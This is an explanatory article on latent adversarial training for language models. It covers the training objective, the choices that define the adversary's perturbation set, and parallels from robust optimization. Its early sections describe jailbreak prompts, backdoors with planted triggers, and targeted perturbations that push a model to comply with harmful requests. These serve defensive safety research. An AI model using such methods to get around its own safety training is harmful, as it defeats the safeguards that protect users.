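# Choosing the allowed perturbations in latent adversarial training of language models

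## What is latent adversarial training, and what does it allow the adversary to do?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a neural network to behave well while an automatic procedure, the inner adversary, disturbs its internal computations. Researchers use it mainly on large language models, to make them harder to trick into harmful answers and to remove bad behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal. Instead of writing prompts, the adversary changes the numbers that the model computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. The developer decides in advance how large these changes may be, in which directions they may go, and at which points of the model and on which prompts the adversary may make them. If these limits are too tight, training misses failures that users will later run into, and if they are too loose, the model trains against disturbances that no prompt could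 cause and its ordinary answers may get worse.

### Activations, fine-tuning and two ways to fail

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers known as the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

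$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the vector of token $t$ after layer $l$. The term $a_t^l$ comes from attention, which carries information from one token to another, and $m_t^l$ comes from a small network that processes each token on its own. Since every layer only adds to the vector it receives, researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

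Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues from earlier work that fine-tuning mostly suppresses an unwanted ability rather than removing it. Two kinds of failure are consistent with this view.

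A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) sort jailbreaks into wrappers, which embed the harmful request in a template such as a role-play, and rewrites, which paraphrase it. A backdoor is a hidden bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a planted trigger. The trigger can be anything, such as a nonsense keyword or a hint that the year is 2024, so a developer who does not know it can hardly write the training examples that would remove the behaviour.

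### Why attack activations when the threat is text?

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and then trains the model on them. The search is easy with images, because a gradient gives the direction of change in each pixel that most increases the model's error, and a program can adjust all the pixels at once. Text is harder to search because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the step from text to tokens is not differentiable, so gradients cannot directly produce an attack. Programs have to swap tokens and rerun the model repeatedly. Sheshadri and colleagues report that R2D2, a defence that trains on adversarial suffixes found in this way, needed 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as plain refusal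 training. Their own method, which attacks embeddings and deeper activations, needed nine times as many as plain refusal training.

Activations are continuous, like pixels, so an adversary can use gradients to search for perturbations to them. Perturbing activations may also trigger failures that are hard to trigger through inputs. In *Latent Adversarial Training*, an early proposal of the method for AI safety, Adam Jermyn (2022) imagines a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. No search over inputs will find that solution. But some part of the model's activations must register that the solution has appeared, and an adversary with access to the activations can trigger the misbehavior by changing that part directly.

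Casper and colleagues state that they want robustness to inputs nobody foresaw, not robustness to latent attacks for its own sake. The method does not assume that a real attacker can change the model's activations. Latent attacks are a relaxation of the problem of unforeseen inputs, meaning a version with fewer restrictions, because the adversary can create many activations that no possible text would produce. The relaxation makes the search tractable, but it also means that the limits on the adversary need careful thought, because nothing in the method itself separates the activations a clever prompt might cause from those that no prompt will.

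The technique came from image recognition. Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, found that image classifiers with robust input layers were still highly sensitive to small changes in their inner layers. They called fine-tuning against such changes latent adversarial training, though Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had already trained against perturbed layers in 2018. Language researchers meanwhile perturbed word embeddings, which count as the network's first activations, to improve robustness or generalization. Casper and colleagues perturbed the residual stream of models with up to seven billion parameters, to defend against backdoors and attacks that had no examples in the training data. Their adversary only pushed the model away from the right answer, and Sheshadri and colleagues then changed it to push the model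 towards a specific wrong answer.

### The objective

To write the method down, cut the model in two at some layer. The lower part $f_\theta$ turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and the upper part $g_\theta$ turns activations into probabilities for the answer; $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Let $y$ be the desired answer and $\mathcal L$ a loss, a number that is small when the model gives $y$ a high probability. The usual choice is $-\log P(y)$. Training then looks for

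$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\delta_i\in\,\mathcal U(x_i)}\ \mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the activations of prompt $x_i$ and $\mathcal U(x_i)$ is the perturbation set, the collection of all changes the adversary may make. The inner maximum picks the most damaging allowed change, and the outer minimum picks the weights that do best in spite of it. In ordinary adversarial training the same formula has $f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)$ in place of $f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i$.

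As written, this adversary is untargeted: it raises the loss on the desired answer and is indifferent to what the model produces instead. A targeted adversary has a bad answer $\tilde y$ in view and solves

$$\min_{\delta\in\,\mathcal U(x)}\ \mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\ \tilde y\big)$$

For a model that should refuse, the untargeted adversary has already won if the output is gibberish, whereas the targeted one has to find a perturbation under which the model complies. In their jailbreak experiments Sheshadri and colleagues use both pressures at once. Writing $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities under the perturbation, their adversary minimizes

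$$-\log P_\delta(\tilde y)\ -\ \log\big(1-P_\delta(y)\big)$$

and the model's weights then minimize the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde y$ exchanged. The second term has a useful property on the model's side. As the harmful answer becomes improbable, $-\log(1-P_\delta(\tilde y))$ flattens out at zero, so training stops pushing once there is little left to suppress.

### One training step

1. The program runs a prompt through $f_\theta$ and records its activations at the chosen layer.
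2. It adds a perturbation $\delta$, runs the rest of the model and computes the adversary's loss. With the weights held fixed, it takes the gradient of that loss with respect to $\delta$ and moves $\delta$ a small step in the direction that helps the adversary.
3. If $\delta$ has left the perturbation set, the program returns it to the nearest allowed point. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ this projection only shortens the vector: with radius 6, the perturbation (6, 8), whose length is 10, becomes (3.6, 4.8). Steps 2 and 3 together, repeated a fixed number of times, are projected gradient descent (PGD).
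4. The program now freezes $\delta$, computes the model's loss with the perturbation still in place, and updates the weights.
5. A separate loss on harmless prompts joins the weight update, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one in the set. He et al. estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in LAT.

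Sheshadri and colleagues use one of two losses on harmless prompts, both applied to the model without the perturbation. One is plain fine-tuning on good answers. The other penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen copy of the original, and they found that it generally preserved performance better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, apply the perturbation on harmless prompts too, and train the model to answer them as the original model would have done without it. Their model must therefore stay useful under attack, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' losses require this only in ordinary conditions.

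### The perturbation set

An adversary without limits can always make the model misbehave. Jermyn's example is a model that should never output the word "kill". The adversary can push the last layer's activations towards that word, and no training of the earlier layers will help. He proposed keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps a tenth of the activations in any layer, and capping the size of each alteration. One reader of his post objected that if the bad behaviour is triggered by a single activation becoming very large, the cap would stop the adversary from triggering it. The reader suggested a limit on the total change instead, which would allow one large change or many small ones. A bound on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the usual choice today, is a limit of this kind.

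The choices that define a perturbation set fit into one expression. Let $\delta_{l,t}$ be the change to the activation of token $t$ at layer $l$. Then

$$\mathcal U(x)=\big\{\delta:\ \|A_l\,\delta_{l,t}\|\le\varepsilon_l,\ \ \delta_{l,t}\in S_l\ \text{ for } l\in K,\ t\in T(x);\ \ \delta_{l,t}=0\ \text{ elsewhere}\big\}$$

Researchers in robust optimization, the mathematics of decisions that must hold up in many possible cases, call the counterpart of such a collection an uncertainty set. A developer has to settle six things:

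- The radius $\varepsilon_l$ limits how long a perturbation may be. Sheshadri and colleagues chose it by trying several values in each experiment, and Casper and colleagues admit that it is hard to choose on principle. Chen and colleagues fix the length exactly, at a strength $\lambda$, which leaves only the surface of the ball.
- The metric, here the matrix $A_l$, determines what counts as long. If $A_l$ changes nothing, the measure is ordinary Euclidean (L2) length. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, however, and whitening rescales the space to even this out. Casper and colleagues add a further limit and clip the perturbed activations to the range they observe in the undisturbed batch.
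- The directions $S_l$ are usually the whole space. They can also shrink to one line, such as the refusal direction, whose removal makes a model stop refusing. If the developer fixes the length and sign as well, the set contains a single perturbation and there is nothing left to search for.
- The layers $K$ may be one early layer, as in Casper and colleagues' experiments on transformers, or several. With several, a change at layer 8 alters what layer 16 receives before the second change arrives, so $f_\theta(x)+\delta$ is shorthand for a chain of interventions.
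- The tokens $T(x)$ are, for Sheshadri and colleagues, those of the prompt alone, because the adversary and the model train on different answers to it. Chen and colleagues add one and the same vector at every token. For a prompt of 100 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers, that leaves the adversary 4,096 numbers to choose where separate vectors would give it 409,600.
- The prompts fix the points around which all these perturbations lie. They are usually harmful requests, but *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a version that uses statements from a personality questionnaire, with an adversary that pushes the model to agree with the undesirable ones.

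### A complete specification

Assogba and colleagues trained four models with LAT in order to compare it with a defence of their own, and published their settings.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Radius | 6.0 |
| Metric | Euclidean length |
| Directions | all |
| Layers | the embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24 |
| Tokens | those of the prompt, if they kept the original procedure |
| Prompts | harmful requests, each with a harmful and a harmless answer |
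| Search | 16 PGD steps, learning rate 0.001 |
| Weight updates | 500 training steps, with four updates per LAT iteration; a small adapter (LoRA, rank 64) learns while the original weights stay fixed |

Their objective is targeted but differs slightly in form from the one above. The adversary maximizes the loss on the harmless answer minus the loss on the harmful one, and the model minimizes this difference. Unlike the version that flattens out at zero, the difference has no lower bound, so the model can keep reducing it by making the harmful answer less likely.

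Even this detailed specification is ambiguous. Taken literally, the bound of 6 covers the perturbations of all tokens together. If it applies to each token separately, a prompt of 100 tokens can carry a total perturbation of length 60. The search may also never reach the boundary. If it starts from zero and each step moves $\delta$ by 0.001 times the gradient, the gradient must have an average length of at least 375 for sixteen steps to cover a distance of 6. With smaller gradients, the learning rate would limit the adversary more than the radius does. Fixed layer numbers also correspond to different relative depths, because the four models differ in their number of layers. Layer 24 is three-quarters of the way up Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but only a little more than halfway up Gemma-2-9B, which has 42.

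*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) avoids that last problem by placing the attack at fixed fractions of each model's depth, roughly 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9. The bad output in this paper is a leak of private information. Its other settings are milder, with a radius of 2.0, eight PGD steps and 60 training steps. Its suppression term also leaves out any token whose log-probability has already fallen below −5, a probability of about 0.7 percent.

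## What does robust optimization say about choosing the cases to guard against?

Sheshadri and colleagues chose their perturbation radius by trying several values. Researchers in robust optimization make the same kind of choice when they plan production or investments using figures that may be wrong. They have worked on it since the 1970s, and for simple problems they can calculate how much protection a given set of cases gives and how much worse guarding against it makes the solution.

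Small errors in an optimization problem's data can make its solution violate the constraints badly. *Robust Optimization*, the field's standard textbook, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, examines PILOT4, a linear program from a public test collection. A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, with coefficients such as −15.79081 that almost certainly come from measurements or forecasts. If these coefficients are wrong by at most 0.1%, a standard solver's solution can violate one of the constraints by 450% of its right-hand side. With random errors of the same size, the solution violates that constraint half the time. Yet guarding against 0.1% errors worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem in the collection.

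In a smaller example from the same book, a company can extract a drug's active agent from two raw materials. Material II supplies the agent slightly more cheaply, at $9,995 per gram against $10,000, so the ordinary solution buys only material II and earns $8,820 if the agent content is exactly as expected. But the agent content of material II can vary by 2%, and that of material I by only 0.5%. If material II comes in 2% weak, the company has to cut production and its profit drops to $6,929. The robust solution buys only material I and earns $8,295 for any agent content within those ranges. The company gives up 6% of the $8,820 profit to avoid a possible 21% drop.

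### The robust counterpart

Take one constraint, $a^\top x\le b$. Here $x$ is the decision, such as the quantities to buy, and $a$ holds the uncertain data, such as prices. Write the data as $a=\bar a+P\zeta$, where $\bar a$ is the best estimate, $\zeta$ is a vector of $L$ unknown numbers, and the matrix $P$ determines how far each of them moves the data. The robust counterpart requires the constraint to hold for every $\zeta$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal Z$:

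$$(\bar a+P\zeta)^\top x\le b\qquad\text{for all }\zeta\in\mathcal Z$$

Ben-Tal and colleagues rest this definition on three assumptions. The decision maker must choose $x$ before learning the data, cannot tolerate any violation while the data lie in the set, and is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data lie in the set. The choice of set therefore determines which failures count as failures of the decision.

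The definition contains infinitely many constraints, but $x$ satisfies all of them if it satisfies the worst one. Let $v=P^\top x$. Its entry $v_i$ is the exposure to the $i$-th unknown, meaning the amount by which the left-hand side rises when $\zeta_i$ goes from 0 to 1. The robust counterpart then becomes

$$\bar a^\top x+\max_{\zeta\in\mathcal Z}v^\top\zeta\ \le\ b$$

and the maximum is a safety margin that the decision maker has to leave free. Its size depends on the shape of the set.

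A **box** allows each unknown $\zeta_i$ to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the others. In the worst case, each $\zeta_i$ is 1 or −1, matching the sign of $v_i$, so the margin is $\sum_i|v_i|$, the L1 norm $\|v\|_1$.

**Ball or ellipsoid.** The vector $\zeta$ may point in any direction, but its Euclidean length is at most $\Omega$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $v^\top\zeta$ is at most $\Omega\|v\|_2$, with equality when $\zeta$ has length $\Omega$ and points along $v$. The same formula covers an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball, because the stretching can be included in $P$.

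In a **budgeted set**, each $|\zeta_i|$ is at most 1 and their sum is at most $\Gamma$. The worst case allocates $\Gamma$ to the largest exposures first, so for a whole number $\Gamma$ the margin is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest values of $|v_i|$.

All three margins are dual norms. The dual of a norm $\|\cdot\|$ is

$$\|v\|_*=\max\{v^\top\zeta:\ \|\zeta\|\le 1\}$$

which is the largest value that $v^\top\zeta$ can take when $\zeta$ has length at most 1 by the original norm. The box is the unit ball of the maximum norm, whose dual is the L1 norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The budgeted set is the unit ball of the norm $\max(\|\zeta\|_\infty,\|\zeta\|_1/\Gamma)$, and its dual adds up the $\Gamma$ largest entries. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, give the general rule. If the set contains all data with $\|M(a-\bar a)\|\le\Delta$,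 for an invertible matrix $M$, the margin is $\Delta\,\|(M^\top)^{-1}x\|_*$. The matrix $M$ does the same job as the metric $A_l$ in the perturbation set of a language model, and a developer may fit it to data.

Suppose a buyer orders 3 tonnes of steel at 10 per tonne, 1 tonne of copper at 12 and 2 tonnes of timber at 4. The expected bill is 50. The prices per tonne may be off by 2, 3 and 1, so the exposures are $v=(6,3,2)$.

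| Set | Worst $\zeta$ | Margin | Money to set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 50 |
| Box | (1, 1, 1) | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 61 |
| Ball, $\Omega=1$ | (6/7, 3/7, 2/7) | √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7 | 57 |
| Budgeted, $\Gamma=2$ | (1, 1, 0) | 6 + 3 = 9 | 59 |

The shape of the set also affects which orders look attractive, because the margin depends on $x$. Suppose one order has exposures (12, 0, 0) and another has (4, 4, 4). The box requires a margin of 12 for both, so diversifying doesn't reduce the margin. The ball requires 12 for the concentrated order and 6.9 for the spread one, and the budgeted set with $\Gamma=2$ requires 12 and 8.

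### Which robust problems can a computer solve?

For the box and the budgeted set, the robust version of a linear program is another linear program with some extra variables. For the ball it is a second-order cone program, which takes more computation but can still be solved efficiently with standard software. Duality handles other sets with flat faces. If the set is $\{\zeta: D\zeta+q\ge 0\}$, the largest value of $v^\top\zeta$ equals the smallest value of $q^\top w$ among vectors $w\ge 0$ with $D^\top w=-v$. Any such $w$ gives an upper bound on the worst case, so the solver only has to find one for which $\bar a^\top x+q^\top w\le b$, instead of checking every $\zeta$ in the set. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that robust linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in their size for most uncertainty sets of practical interest.

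Because the constraint is linear, any $x$ that satisfies it for two cases also satisfies it for every weighted average of them. Filling in the set to make it convex therefore doesn't change which $x$ satisfy the constraint for every case.

The robust counterpart is harder to solve when the constraint is quadratic in the unknowns. If the set is a single ellipsoid, the robust counterpart can still be rewritten exactly as a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that computers can solve. If the set is a polyhedron or an intersection of several ellipsoids, the robust counterpart is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time unless P = NP.

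Finding the worst case can be hard. A linear function rises in one direction, and a program can follow it to the edge of the set. A convex quadratic function can rise in opposite directions, and over a box it reaches its maximum at a corner. A box in 50 dimensions has more than $10^{15}$ corners, and the function can be higher at many of them than at all neighbouring corners without reaching its maximum there. Even estimating the maximum to within 4% is NP-hard, according to Ben-Tal and colleagues. Casper and colleagues intersect a ball with a box when they clip their perturbed activations. This intersection adds little computation if the function is linear, but it can make the worst case intractable to find if the function is quadratic.

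When no reformulation exists, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, recommend the adversarial approach, which solves the problem for a handful of cases, searches the set for a case that breaks the solution, adds that case, and solves again. They report that it often reaches the optimum in a few rounds. Latent adversarial training alternates in much the same way between finding perturbations that break the model and training against them. The adversarial approach guarantees robustness only if the search finds a violating case whenever one exists. That search is easy for a linear constraint over a ball but can be NP-hard for a quadratic constraint over a box.

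### From Soyster's box to a budget

A. L. Soyster introduced robust linear programming in 1973. His method protects against every coefficient taking its worst value at the same time, which means guarding against the whole box, and this is very pessimistic when there are many unknowns. Suppose a decision has exposure 1 to each of 100 unknowns, and each unknown can be off by at most 1. Protecting against the whole box requires a margin of 100. But if the errors are independent and have mean zero, their sum has a standard deviation of at most 10, so a total near 100 will practically never occur.

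Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed the budgeted set in 2004 to reduce this conservatism. Their version lets at most $\Gamma$ coefficients deviate from their estimates. Setting $\Gamma=0$ means trusting the estimates completely, and setting $\Gamma=L$ gives Soyster's box again.

To choose $\Gamma$ or $\Omega$, one can ask how often the constraint will fail if the unknowns are random. Assume that the $\zeta_i$ are independent, have mean zero and stay between −1 and 1. Then for any fixed decision

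$$\Pr\big(v^\top\zeta>\Omega\|v\|_2\big)\ \le\ e^{-\Omega^2/2}$$

To prove this, we first note that for any $t>0$, each factor $\mathbb E\,e^{tv_i\zeta_i}$ is at most $e^{t^2v_i^2/2}$, because $\zeta_i$ is bounded and has mean zero. The $\zeta_i$ are independent, so multiplying these bounds gives $\mathbb E\,e^{tv^\top\zeta}\le e^{t^2\|v\|_2^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability above is at most $e^{t^2\|v\|_2^2/2-t\Omega\|v\|_2}$, which equals $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$ when $t=\Omega/\|v\|_2$.

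Since $\Omega\|v\|_2$ is the margin for a ball of radius $\Omega$, the bound gives a maximum failure rate for each radius. A radius of 3.26 keeps the failure rate below 0.5%, and a radius of 7.44 keeps it below one in a trillion, regardless of the number of unknowns. The intersection of the ball with the box has the same guarantee, and it is useful when there are few unknowns because the ball alone can require more margin than the largest possible overrun. In the buyer's example, a ball of radius 3.26 requires a margin of 22.8, although the bill can never exceed its estimate by more than 11.

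The corresponding bound for the budgeted set is $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2L)}$. It follows from the bound for the ball, because every point of the box within distance $\Gamma/\sqrt L$ of the centre also satisfies the budget. Bertsimas and Sim's version assumes independent and symmetrically distributed coefficients. For a failure rate of 0.5% with 10 unknowns, $\Gamma$ must be 10.3. The budgeted set is then the whole box, so the bound doesn't justify using a smaller set. With 100 unknowns, $\Gamma$ must be 33, and with 4,096 it must be 208, or about 5% of the number of unknowns.

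Ben-Tal and colleagues compare the sets on a portfolio of 199 risky assets and cash. Cash returns 5% a year. The riskiest asset returns 35% on average but may lose 30% or gain 100%, and the others lie in between. With the box, the investor assumes that every risky asset does as badly as possible and keeps all the money in cash. The budgeted set and the intersection of ball and box both lead to diversified portfolios. With a probability of at least 99.5%, the first earns at least 10.1% and the second at least 12.0%. Unlike the box, these two sets use the fact that the returns are independent. For the same probability, the budgeted set contains the intersection of ball and box, so it can never guarantee a higher return, but it keeps the problem linear.

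These bounds depend heavily on the errors being independent. If one coin toss sets all 100 unknowns in the earlier example to 1 or all to −1, each $\zeta_i$ still has mean zero and stays within its range. But a margin of 32.6 now fails half the time, whereas the bound for independent errors gives a failure rate of 0.5%. If the decision maker knows only the means and covariances, Bertsimas and colleagues bound the failure probability by $1/(1+\Delta^2)$ for an ellipsoid of radius $\Delta$ shaped by the covariance. Keeping failures below 0.5% then requires a radius of 14.1 instead of 3.26.

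Each bound also applies to only one constraint. To keep the chance that any of 1,000 constraints fails below 0.5%, one can limit each constraint's chance of failure to a thousandth of that, which raises the radius for independent errors from 3.26 to 4.94. The increase is modest because the failure rate falls quickly as the radius grows.

Some conservatism comes from how the problem is written or solved rather than from the size of the uncertainty set. Gorissen and colleagues consider the constraint $(2+\zeta)x\le1$ with $|\zeta|\le1$, which allows any $x$ up to 1/3. In ordinary linear programming, it could be rewritten as $(2+\zeta)x+s=1$ with a slack variable $s\ge0$, and the two forms are equivalent when the data are certain. In the robust version, the same $x$ and $s$ must satisfy the equation for every $\zeta$, which is possible only if $x=0$. They also cite a finding by Dan Iancu and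 Nikolaos Trichakis that several solutions may be equally good in the worst case but differ in other cases, so a solver that optimizes only the worst case may return a poor one. The remedy is to solve a second problem that optimizes performance in the ordinary case while holding the worst-case result fixed.

### Does a robust solution hold up when the data are wrong?

Bertsimas and colleagues tested three sets of possible returns on an investor who divides money between ten risky assets and cash, and wants a high expected return with a low probability of losing money. The data were 300 monthly returns of stock and bond indices. If next month's return follows the same distribution as the past ones, the best portfolio comes from a stochastic program that directly minimizes the probability of a loss, but solving it is NP-hard. The robust versions instead require that the portfolio lose no money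 for any return in a set.

One set was an ellipsoid around the average returns, shaped by their covariance. Another was a budgeted set, in which returns could fall towards their lower limits, but only by a limited total amount. The third, a tail set, contained the average returns over every group of a given number of past months, together with mixtures of those averages. Solving each version for 200 sizes of the set, 600 problems in all, took just under ten minutes on a laptop. Eight instances of the stochastic program took about 5.2 hours, and the slowest took more than two.

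On the original data, the stochastic program gave the best portfolios, as it must, but it lowered the probability of a loss by at most 2–3% compared with the ellipsoid and the tail set. The budgeted set was generally more conservative and did worse. The next test multiplied every past return by a random factor within 1% or 2% of one. At 1%, the probability of a loss for the stochastic program's portfolios rose by as much as 5–6%, and no method was best throughout. At 2%, at least one robust method beat the stochastic program at every return level. The budgeted portfolios hardly changed, even in a further test at 5%, where all the other methods' results deteriorated severely.

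Each perturbed result comes from a single random trial, though the paper calls it typical, and the problem is small, with only ten assets. Faster computers and solvers would also shrink the difference in running time. The reversal in the ranking is more informative. An investor who assumed the historical data were exactly right would have rejected the budgeted set as wasteful, but it was the most reliable choice once the data were slightly wrong.

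### Why a set need not contain the likely cases

Gorissen and colleagues point out that a set chosen to contain the true parameter $\zeta$ with the desired probability is usually far too large. For example, if a constraint should hold 95% of the time, the set could be a ball that contains $\zeta$ 95% of the time. The resulting decision satisfies the constraint at least 95% of the time, but the constraint also holds for many cases outside the ball, so a smaller ball would usually be enough.

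The simplest example is the set that contains only $\zeta=0$. A continuous random parameter has zero probability of taking that exact value. But if its components are independent and symmetric around zero, a decision that barely satisfies the constraint at zero still satisfies it half the time, because the errors are as likely to help as to hurt.

Their main example has ten independent components with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the components are also normally distributed. Then the squared length of $\zeta$ follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, whose median is 9.34, so a ball that contains $\zeta$ half the time has radius $\sqrt{9.34}=3.06$. The constraint fails only if $v^\top\zeta$ exceeds the margin $3.06\,\|v\|_2$. Since $v^\top\zeta$ is normal with standard deviation $\|v\|_2$, the probability of failure is the probability that a standard normal variable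 exceeds 3.06, which is 0.11%. Gorissen and colleagues get $7\times10^{-21}$ because they use 9.3, the squared radius, as the radius. Their point still holds after the correction, since a set meant to allow failures half the time allows them about once in 900 cases.

The discrepancy grows with the number of components. An activation in many language models has 4,096 components, and with that many the median squared length is 4,095.3.

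| Components | Radius of the ball that contains $\zeta$ half the time | Probability that the constraint fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.06 | 0.11% |
| 4,096 | 64.0 | below $10^{-891}$ |

A decision maker who can accept a failure rate of 0.1% needs a radius of 3.09 in all three cases. With 4,096 components, the ball that contains $\zeta$ half the time requires a margin about 21 times as large. The smaller ball still keeps the failure rate within 0.1%, even though it almost never contains $\zeta$.

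Once the decision is fixed, the constraint fails only on one side of a flat boundary, where $v^\top\zeta$ is too large. If the constraint holds throughout a ball that just touches this boundary, it also holds everywhere else on the ball's side, however far from the ball. A random vector with 4,096 components has a length of about 64, but only its component in the direction of $v$ affects the constraint, and that component is typically about 1 in size.

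Ben-Tal and colleagues give an extreme case in which each unknown is 1 or −1 with equal probability. With $L$ unknowns, every possible $\zeta$ has length $\sqrt L$, so a ball of radius 7.44 contains none of them once there are 56 or more unknowns. A decision that is robust over this ball still has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing.

This argument depends on the boundary being flat. If failure instead occurred in every direction whenever $\zeta$ was longer than 64, a decision protected up to that length would fail half the time, and the decision maker would need a set that contains the likely cases.

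### Responsibility stops at the edge of the set

Without such assumptions about probability or geometry, the guarantee covers only the cases in the set. Ben-Tal and colleagues describe a decision maker who will certainly survive if the parameters are off by no more than 15%, but may die if they are off by 15.1%. Someone who worries about 15.1% has to enlarge the set. Civil engineers similarly calculate how thick a supporting bar needs to be, then multiply that thickness by 1.2 or 1.5 to allow for faulty materials and inaccurate models.

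A less abrupt alternative is the globalized robust counterpart, which requires the constraint to hold everywhere inside the set and limits the violation outside it to a constant $\alpha$ times the distance from the set. For a linear constraint and a ball, this adds only the condition $\|v\|_2\le\alpha$. The buyer's exposures $v=(6, 3, 2)$ give $\|v\|_2=7$. If she sets aside 57 to cover every case in the unit ball and the prices end up half a unit outside it, she overspends by at most $7\times 0.5=3.5$.

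A solution optimized over a small set of cases may also protect against many cases outside it, so the set's size alone does not determine how good the solution is. Gorissen and colleagues advise testing the solution on a set that reflects real conditions, which may differ from the one used in the optimization. For example, one might optimize over an ellipsoid to limit conservatism, then test over the box in which the real data lie. If the solution is too conservative, they revise the set and solve again.

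## Which of these results still hold for a neural network?

The safety margins for robust linear programs are exact because the constraints are linear in the unknown data. A language model's loss is not linear in its activations, but it is nearly linear over a small enough perturbation set, and there the same margins take the form of penalties on the gradient. The linear approximation becomes inaccurate over larger sets, and several of the guarantees no longer hold.

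### The first-order approximation

Let $\ell(\delta)$ be the loss on one prompt after the adversary adds $\delta$ to the activations. The gradient $v=\nabla\ell(0)$ contains the rate at which the loss rises with each activation number. For small $\delta$, the loss is about $\ell(0)+v^\top\delta$, so

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal U}\ell(\delta)\ \approx\ \ell(0)+\max_{\delta\in\mathcal U}v^\top\delta$$

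The last term is the support function of the set $\mathcal U$, evaluated at the gradient. It is the margin of a linear constraint, with the gradient in place of the exposures. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives it for changes to a network's input under any $L_p$ bound, and the algebra is the same for activations.

| Perturbation set | Penalty | With gradient (3, 4) |
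|---|---|---|
| L2 ball of radius ε | $\varepsilon\lVert v\rVert_2$ | 5ε |
| L∞ ball (each entry at most ε) | $\varepsilon\lVert v\rVert_1$ | 7ε |
| L1 ball (entries sum to at most ε in size) | $\varepsilon\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ | 4ε |
| Ellipsoid, $\lVert A\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\lVert (A^\top)^{-1}v\rVert_2$ | 3.6ε if $A$ doubles the second entry |
| L2 ball inside a subspace | $\varepsilon\lVert\Pi v\rVert_2$, where $\Pi$ projects onto the subspace | 3ε if only the first entry may change |
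| A list of $K$ perturbations $\varepsilon d_1,\dots,\varepsilon d_K$ | $\varepsilon\max_k d_k^\top v$ | 3ε for $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,-1)$ |

The worst perturbation in the L2 ball points along the gradient and equals (0.6ε, 0.8ε). In the L∞ ball both entries move by ε, and in the L1 ball only the entry with the larger gradient moves, also by ε. In the last row, the perturbation along (0, −1) lowers the loss, and the penalty would rise to 4ε if the developer allowed both signs.

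The same ε can give very different penalties in different norms. If a gradient has 4,096 entries of equal size, the penalty for the L∞ ball is 64 times that for the L2 ball.

Soft limits work similarly. The adversary may choose any $\delta$, but $h(\delta)$ is subtracted from its objective. The penalty is then the largest value of $v^\top\delta-h(\delta)$, which is the Fenchel conjugate of $h$ at $v$. For example, $h(\delta)=\|\delta\|_2^2/2$ gives a penalty of $\|v\|_2^2/2$, or 12.5 for the gradient (3, 4). *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this relation to choose a penalty on the gradient and derive the matching adversary.

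### When is the approximation good enough?

The approximation's error shrinks faster than ε. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows this for an objective that averages the clean and the attacked loss, which halves the penalty. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the error is at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. With a gradient of length 5 and $\beta=10$, a radius of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.5 and an error of at most 0.05. At a radius of 1, the penalty is 5, but the error can also be as large as 5.

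The first-order approximation is inaccurate when the model is already confident. Suppose the log-odds of the desired answer are 10, and a perturbation of length ε can lower them by ε. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-10})$, about 0.00005, and the gradient is just as small. For ε = 12, the approximation predicts a worst loss of 0.0006, but the true value is $\log(1+e^{2})$, about 2.1. A similar problem arises with a model that confidently refuses plain harmful requests. Its gradient at those requests is close to zero, so a gradient penalty has almost nothing to reduce.

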